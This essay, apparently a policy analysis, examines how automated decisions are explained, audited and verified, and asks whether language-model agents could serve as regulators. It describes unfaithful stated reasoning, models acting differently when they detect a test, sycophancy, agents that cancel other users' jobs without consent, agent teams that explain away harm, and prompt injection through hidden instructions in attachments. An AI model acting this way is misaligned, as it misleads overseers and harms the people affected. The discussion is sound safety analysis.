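A woman who earns €30,000 and has been in her job for three years scores 42 and is refused a loan. She would have got it with €8,000 more income, with two more years in the job, or with €4,000 more and one more year. All three explanations are true, and the lender decides which one to give her.

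That choice matters more when a true explanation would embarrass the lender. In an example from Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job. Either of these changes would have got her the loan:

| | Her application | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
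| Income | €25,000 | €28,000 | €26,000 |
| Gender | Female | Male | Female |
| Employment | Temporary | Temporary | Permanent |
| Age | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| Number of facts changed | | 2 | 3 |
| Distance from her application | | 1.044 | 1.025 |

The distance combines the sizes of the changes. A different gender or type of employment counts as 1, income counts as a share of €10,000 and age as a share of five years, the widest differences among the explanations that the lender considered:

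A: √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.044

B: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.025

If the lender has promised to give the explanation that changes the fewest facts, it must choose A, which reveals that gender affected the decision. If it has promised to give the one at the shortest distance, it can choose B. Both criteria are standard, so a lender that has promised neither can look at the explanations before picking a criterion.

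Hinns and colleagues tested a similar deception on census data. The provider in their test avoided every explanation that involved sex, relationship or marital status, but claimed only to prefer explanations that required few changes. An auditor with the full code found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but in the first 100, eight explanations were worse than the stated criterion would have produced. They therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures over trying to catch cheating later. A regulator could go further and require lenders to disclose any explanation in which changing gender or race alone would have reversed the decision.

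Other methods, such as LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each fact contributed to a result by altering the case many times and recording how the answer changes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack on these methods that Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated in 2020. The altered cases look unlike real ones, so a discriminatory program can detect them and pass them to a harmless model. The explanations then look fair while real applicants still face discrimination. A company can also "fairwash" its system by explaining it with a simple, fair-looking rule that gives nearly the same answers.

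The law has moved towards explanations that ordinary people can use. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automatic credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the assessment used and how, so a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could show how different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

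Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company that does this must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court could then check the explanation against the system behind it. The customer could not do that alone, and as Hinns and colleagues show, even an expert might need many cases to do so.

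Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a "high-risk" AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, but not critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. Rost describes its scope and enforceability as unclear, and its start date is also uncertain. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a later law, has postponed the first three sections of the act's chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for these uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and provisions that the law did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

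On that reading, people already have the right. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that the right covers no systems before December 2027. Until a court settles this, people have a safer claim under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

### Outside audits

An explanation of one refusal cannot show whether a lender refuses women more often than men. An auditor can test this by submitting many applications and comparing the answers. Kroll and colleagues regard such testing as the least powerful way to examine software, because an auditor who can also read the code can test its parts separately and search for faults more effectively. Such testing also works only if the auditor gets the same answers that other people would get for the same applications.

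*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters investigation of Meta, which has a searchable public library of its advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators were using to look for scams in the library, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scams it found. The regulators therefore saw fewer scams than they would have found with searches Meta had not anticipated.

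A dishonest company may need to change very little. Suppose that an auditor submits 400 loan applications, half from each of two groups, and that the lender may approve the groups at rates no more than 5 percentage points apart. The true gap is 6 points. Godinot and colleagues show that

answers to falsify ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

which here is (0.06 − 0.05) × 200 = 2. If the smaller group had only 40 applications, one false answer would be enough.

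The auditor can set traps by including applications for which it already knows the real answer, perhaps because somebody applied earlier as an ordinary customer. If the auditor includes k traps among n applications, the lender falsifies m answers and each trap has a probability q of going unrecognised, then

chance of catching the lender = 1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)ᵏ

With two false answers, five traps and q = 0.8, the chance is only 2 per cent.

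Godinot and colleagues propose making the lender answer thousands of applications in advance and lock in the answers. The auditor then retrieves a few hundred of them with a cryptographic method that hides which ones it has chosen. The lender has to falsify answers throughout the larger pool, which gives the traps a better chance. The researchers calculated the effect for several sets of real data, assuming that a company wanted to hide half of its true gap and that the auditor had 50 traps:

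| Decisions and groups compared | Chance of detection in an ordinary audit | Chance of detection with hidden choices |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of reoffending, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Predictions of credit card default, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Detection of hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hidden choices roughly doubled the chance of detection in most of the tests, but the chance was still low in the last row, where the gap was small and the smaller group made up only 8 per cent of the cases. An auditor can raise the chance by sampling the groups equally. The method cannot stop a company from treating the whole pool better than its real customers.

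Other recent work suggests simpler precautions. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company that chooses the audit sample can make it look representative and fair even when the full data are unfair, and recommends larger samples that the auditor controls. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies auditors who have their own evidence about the right answers, which helps as long as the company doesn't know that evidence. Auditors can also pool their results, but *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that one of them may be working for the company.

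A benefit agency could fairly easily falsify its answers to an auditor's test cases. A legal right to the records of real decisions would avoid much of this problem. Past payments would be harder to falsify because claimants have letters and bank statements that show what they received.

### Logs and cryptographic proof

People who know the rule may still be unable to check whether the software applied it correctly. The Houston school district used scores from a private company's statistical model when deciding which teachers to dismiss. The district did not verify the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code than a teacher would get.

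In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that this violated due process. The judge rejected a separate claim that the scores measured teaching too poorly to have any rational use. The judge wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the policy without making the company reveal its trade secret. The district settled that autumn and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

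A decision log, like the audit trail that Citron proposed, would have made the scores easier to check. Auditors, courts and officials who hear appeals can use it to repeat the calculation, although an agency could not publish a log full of private information. A log can also mislead people if its operator can alter the underlying records. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices on the basis of shortfalls recorded by an accounting system called Horizon. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had serious faults, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change branch accounts without the branch's knowledge.

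Cryptography can prevent an operator from secretly rewriting its records. Kroll and colleagues recommend cryptographic commitments, in which the operator runs a file through a program that produces a short code, then publishes the code. Nobody can work out the file from the code, and the operator cannot later substitute a different file that matches it.

The agency would publish a commitment to its rule before making any decisions. For each decision, it would then publish commitments to the person's data and to the result. A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone confirm that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result, without revealing any of the three. If somebody challenges the decision, a court can order the agency to reveal what it committed to. In a lottery, the agency could also commit to a secret random number in advance and combine it with numbers that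 the applicants choose. This would prevent it from rerunning the draw until it got the winners it wanted.

Such a proof establishes what Kroll and colleagues call "procedural regularity", meaning that the agency applied announced rules consistently. They stress that this does not make the rules good. Robodebt could have met the standard by averaging everyone's income in the same way. A proof also would not reveal that a clerk had typed in the wrong income. In Houston, it could have shown that the company calculated teachers' scores as announced, but not that the scores measured good teaching.

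Commitments would also help with the lender who chooses an explanation first and a criterion afterwards, because a regulator could make the lender commit to the criterion before any customer applies. But designers have to plan for these proofs from the start, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs can be inefficient for some systems.

### When secrecy is justified

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to detect benefit and tax fraud. It linked records from many agencies and flagged people in selected neighbourhoods for investigation. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly because people might otherwise adapt their behaviour. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI for violating the right to private life. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But the government had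 not given even the court enough information to verify how SyRI worked, so nobody outside the government could check whether it discriminated against poor or immigrant neighbourhoods.

The same state also keeps the formal model of the Maeslant barrier's movement software confidential, citing national security. The case for secrecy is much stronger here, because a saboteur could search a published model for a combination of failures that leaves the barrier stuck. The model also makes no judgements about individuals, so nobody needs to see it to contest a penalty.

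The water levels at which Rijkswaterstaat's barrier closes are public, and so are the 40 properties that Beers and colleagues checked. An engineer in another country can therefore argue that the list omits an important property. But that engineer has to trust that the researchers carried out the checks properly, and cannot search the model for more flaws like the one they found in the pumps' power supply. With SyRI, by contrast, the government withheld the criteria themselves.

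An independent team with security clearance could repeat the checks on the barrier. Each check took less than 40 minutes, so all 40 would take under 27 hours on the same computer. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually convince the public as well. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) discusses them as an answer for regulators whose tools could become useless once disclosed. But a proof about such a large model would probably take a great deal of computation, and the independent team would be a reasonable substitute.

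### Does inspection improve outcomes?

Inspectors can find many faults in a system without reducing the number of people it harms, since somebody still has to fix what they find. The best experiment on this took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to say falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and that the factories they inspected then polluted less.

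The evidence on algorithms is weaker. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' software for identifying a person's gender from a photograph. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions the following year and found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not covered had error rates of 22 and 31 per cent for this group. This suggests that the publicity worked. But there are no earlier figures for those two companies to compare, and the other three may have improved mainly on the kind of photograph in the test.

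The court cases provide even less evidence about outcomes. Houston stopped dismissing teachers based on unverifiable scores and the Netherlands stopped using SyRI, but neither ruling shows whether later decisions were more accurate.

Australia's employment department could test by experiment whether outside inspection reduces mistakes in its benefit penalties, because it already has a catalogue of the rules in its software. It could choose half the rules at random and give outside inspectors access to the code, the logs and the relevant law. After a year, experts who did not know which rules had been inspected would re-examine a random sample of penalties and trace each mistake to a rule. If the inspected rules caused clearly fewer mistakes, inspection would have been worthwhile, and the department could extend it to the other half. Counting the faults that inspectors reported would not show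 whether inspection reduced mistakes, because inspectors would find more faults wherever they looked.

Explanations need a separate test because the evidence that they improve decisions is mixed. The department could send detailed reasons to a random half of the people it penalises and its usual notice to the rest, then have experts check a sample of penalties from each group for errors. If the detailed reasons work, a larger share of wrongful penalties should be reversed in the group that received them, without a large rise in hopeless appeals.

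## Language-model agents as regulators

Australia's employment department can give inspectors a catalogue of the rules in its software. It would have no such catalogue if it used a language-model agent. Such an agent is an AI system that reads and writes ordinary text and operates other software, for example to renew a licence or stop a payment. The department could give the agent written instructions, but nobody could work out in advance how the agent would apply them to every claimant.

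### What runs and what governments have announced

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates set an ambitious target of moving half of government services and operations to AI agents within two years. The services already running are mostly simpler than this target suggests. According to *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences and medical appointments without waiting for a request. In July, Ajman announced its first trade licence renewal by an agent. Dubai's electricity and water authority counts 16 of its 21 services as autonomous, but 13 of those involve a system for reconciling payments. Ordinary software could do much of this work, so these services reveal little about how well agents judge difficult cases.

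The federal government has also launched agents for procurement and tax auditing, which probably call for more judgement. In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, says that every federal agent must connect to a central system that logs its actions and reasoning, and that people and other AI systems audit the logs. He considers about 30 per cent of services too risky for agents, and calls any decision that affects someone's livelihood "a red line". This limit is sensible but needs a definition, because even routine decisions can affect a livelihood. If an agent refuses to renew a trade licence, for example, a shop may have to close.

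Albania's prime minister announced in September 2025 that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and take over decisions on public tenders. At the time, Diella was an assistant that helped people get documents from a government website. Reuters reported that the government had given no details of how people would oversee Diella.

In January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, began a programme in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. Programmes like this offer little evidence about agents that penalise people on their own, so that evidence has to come mainly from experiments.

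### What an agent could do better

An agent could take account of circumstances that the people who wrote a rule never considered. South Africa's relief grant counted 700 rand from an applicant's brother as income even if the money was for their mother's medicine. An agent could read the brother's message and the pharmacy receipt and recognize what the money was for. In Ashby's terms, it could distinguish more kinds of case. It would still need legal authority to treat those cases differently, because an agent that ignores a regulation it finds unfair is making law, as Colorado's programmers did.

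A language-model agent could also explain the decision in the applicant's own language at any hour, read her objection and ask for the document that would settle the matter. People in Indiana who received notices of "failure to cooperate" had nobody to call. WAM reports that TAMM has completed more than 1.9 million cases through conversational AI. That shows people will use such a service, but it doesn't measure how often the service was right.

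Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, doubt that machines can replace this kind of judgement. Writing mainly about soldiers, they argue that experienced people notice morally important facts that nobody could write down as rules, so a machine would miss them. The argument is strong against a benefit system with five accepted excuses, but weaker against language models, which learn from examples and respond to many things that nobody wrote down. Testing is needed to find out whether they respond to the right things.

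Letting a language model read free text also creates a new weakness. An applicant, or the applicant's own AI assistant, can learn which phrases tend to get claims approved, or attach a document containing a hidden instruction to approve the claim. Applicants can lie on a tick-box form too, but they can't use their answers to give the system instructions.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

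An agent can always produce a reason for its decision, but that reason may have had nothing to do with the decision. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

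Both models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. But the result matters for the Emirati logs, because a complete record of an agent's written reasoning could still omit what decided the case. If a claimant's surname changed the decision, an auditor might find only a paragraph about missing payslips.

Officials give misleading reasons too, but an agency can check an agent's reasons with the kind of test that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. It could resubmit old files with only the surname changed and count how often the decision changes but the stated reasons don't mention the name. The agency would learn how far to trust the reasons it sends out, though an individual claimant still wouldn't learn the true reason for her refusal.

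### Whether the same case gets the same answer

Unlike a ramp meter's formula, which always gives the same rate for the same reading, a language model may give different answers to the same file, partly because developers usually let it choose at random among likely words. Even with this randomness switched off, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers in 2025 when they gave a model the same request 1,000 times. The answers varied because the server handled requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly altered the arithmetic. An applicant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the system. The researchers rewrote the software so that all 1,000 answers were identical, and an agency could require the same.

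Even then, a small change of wording might change the result. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) discusses research by Anthropic staff on whether models repeat the same mistakes or make different ones each time. The mistakes varied more as tasks became harder. Kinne objects that this measures a model's consistency, not whether its answers fit the facts.

For a claimant, scattered mistakes reward persistence. If an agent accepts a certain excuse in 30 per cent of attempts, somebody who rewords it and tries three times has a 66 per cent chance of success:

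1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

The agency could instead run each case five times and take the majority answer. If a single run is right 80 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. But voting makes results worse for any kind of case the model usually gets wrong. If it errs in 80 per cent of runs on such cases, the majority is wrong 94 per cent of the time, and the decisions look consistent even though most are wrong.

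### What an update changes

In Australia the law changed but the software did not. A new version of an agent's model may instead change how it applies the same instructions, and the change would reach every office on the same day. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Results from OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good. The company withdrew the update within days, after users complained.

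A benefit agent that became slightly too strict might go unnoticed for longer. Wood and Rebera add that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. An agency could treat a new version like a change in the law, rerunning its test cases and refusing to switch until somebody has examined each decision that changed. Its contract would have to let it keep the old version until then.

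### When a team of agents does the work

A large agency would probably use several agents, one to collect documents, another to assess income and another to calculate payments. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Treating those 27 and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient on average, while the budget allowed treatment for only 14. The program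 could not meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how far to sacrifice one for the other.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, in about 30 runs of each arrangement. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means it missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models.

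Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part, so teams tested the finished program less often, and agents that noticed a harmful result were more likely to leave it to others or explain it away. The table compares several arrangements with the ordinary team and shows how much of each improvement remained after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

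| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Extra cases caught after allowing for these behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

The manager made one of the programmers the safety lead, in charge of the whole program's safety and allowed to change anyone's work. The document set out the safety requirements before work began, and seems to have helped by making every agent more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The improvement from the group chat was small enough to be due to chance.

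The comparison of arrangements is a proper experiment, but the explanation is less certain. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour with access to each run's outcome, which could have biased it towards finding negligence in the bad runs. However, the researchers required it to support each finding with a quotation. In a second task, where agents built a program to recommend news articles, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at 3 points. An agency that upgraded its agents therefore could not have predicted from one task how the new team would behave on another. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents might differ.

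The failure resembles the one between policy staff and lawyers in Australia's employment department, and the remedy may be similar. A person, or at least an agent, must be responsible for what happens to the claimant and allowed to change any step that leads to that outcome.

### When everyone has an agent

The people under a regulator may also have agents of their own, competing for the same appointments or money. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of handling this in 77 invented scenarios. Either a single coordinator served everyone, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could send each other messages. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings:

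| Setting | Measure | One coordinator | An agent for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a deadline | Value of finished changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic, with facts arriving over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

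In the remaining setting, groups ordered meals or booked trips. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen members, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba often stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so judging only by the total score would favour it even though the affected users had not agreed to it.

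In 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5 failed an urgent patient at the clinic, an agent had all the relevant facts but still didn't make the booking, so communication was not the main problem. Many of its agents offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions raised the team's success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent. For the group orders, the best simple remedy was to block checkout until an agent had read its messages. With this change, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when rerun unchanged.

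The results favour a coordinator, or at least firm common rules, when many agents want the same thing. But a coordinator is a delegated regulator, with power over everyone's appointments and no duty to take any one person's side. A hospital that used one should tell patients why their operations were postponed and give them a way to object.

Agents that run the same model can also coordinate poorly because they make similar choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests to complete up to eight jobs. Groups of Gemini agents completed an average of 5.5 jobs when all nine agents saw the same number and 7.25 when each saw a different number. The different numbers let the agents in a group spread out their choices, although the overall share choosing each option hardly changed. Different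 numbers did not help Claude Haiku agents, which always made the same choice.

### What an outside evaluator could verify

A government that buys an agent also depends on what the developer reports about the underlying model. A recent test of how far outsiders can check such reports involves Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims it did not intend. The argument rests on a chain of claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret, that severe unknown flaws are very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm.

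METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, but not whether Anthropic had collected the evidence properly or left some out. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

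Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

Two weeks later METR published work on a different risk, that of AI speeding up AI research, based on much wider access that included unpublished data and interviews with staff. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public could check less of the reasoning this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators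 had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement).

A benefit agency needs to know whether an agent decides certain cases correctly, which is an easier question than the one METR had to answer. The agency can learn a good deal by testing the agent on those cases, but the tests could miss a flaw that appears only in rare conditions. To find such a flaw, it would have to rely on the developer or on evaluators with more access than its own staff.

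### Three ways to use an agent

An agency could let an agent decide cases, have it draft decisions for an official, or ask it to write a fixed rule that people approve and ordinary software applies. The last option is close to being used. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini.

| | Agent decides | Agent drafts for an official | Agent writes a fixed rule |
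|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual circumstances | Can count | Can count if the official reads the file | Count only if the rule covers them |
| Same facts submitted twice | Result may differ | Result may differ | Same result |
| Stated reason | May not be the cause | The official may simply adopt the draft's reason | The rule and the recorded facts |
| New version of the model | May change any decision | May change any draft | Changes nothing until people adopt a new rule |

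The experiments with biased advice and Niu's account of imperial secretaries suggest that an official's signature can add little. A fixed rule avoids most of the problems with agents but has the old problem of not fitting everyone's circumstances. An agent could write a rule with 500 exceptions to cover more cases, but few people could then read it.

The sepsis experiment also shows a risk of fixed rules, because the agents there were writing a program for others to use. The teams wrote programs that missed many more patients, and nobody had approved that choice. But the researchers discovered this by running each program on 100 patients whose condition they knew, and people can test any written rule the same way before applying it to anyone.

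### A trial to choose between them

Suppose the agency wants to know who had a good reason for missing an appointment. It could compare the three designs by randomly assigning new cases to them and to officials working without AI. Nobody would lose a payment during the trial, whatever the decision. People would approve the fixed rule beforehand, and the officials would have their normal workload, since a reviewer with more time than usual would make the drafting design look better than it is.

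Experts who did not know which design had produced a decision would then interview 1,000 people from each group. If one design was wrong in 4 per cent of cases and another in 2 per cent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.008

so a gap of 2 percentage points would probably not be chance. The experts should count wrongful penalties separately from wrongly accepted excuses, and sample unusual cases separately.

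The agency would also resubmit some files with different wording, a different surname or a hidden instruction to approve the claim. It should not rely on invented cases alone, because a model may recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to reasoning about how a test works heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Volkswagen's software did the opposite and behaved better under test, but either difference would mislead the agency.

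If the fixed rule imposed about as few wrongful penalties as the agent, the agency should choose the rule, because people can read it, argue about it and know when it changes. If the agent did clearly better on unusual cases, the rule could settle the ordinary ones and the agent could draft decisions on the rest for officials. If officials using these drafts were no more accurate than the agent alone, the agency would have a reason to let the agent accept excuses by itself. It would have less reason to let the agent impose penalties, because a claimant who loses her rent money can hold an official to account, and the reason the agent gives may not be why it decided against her.
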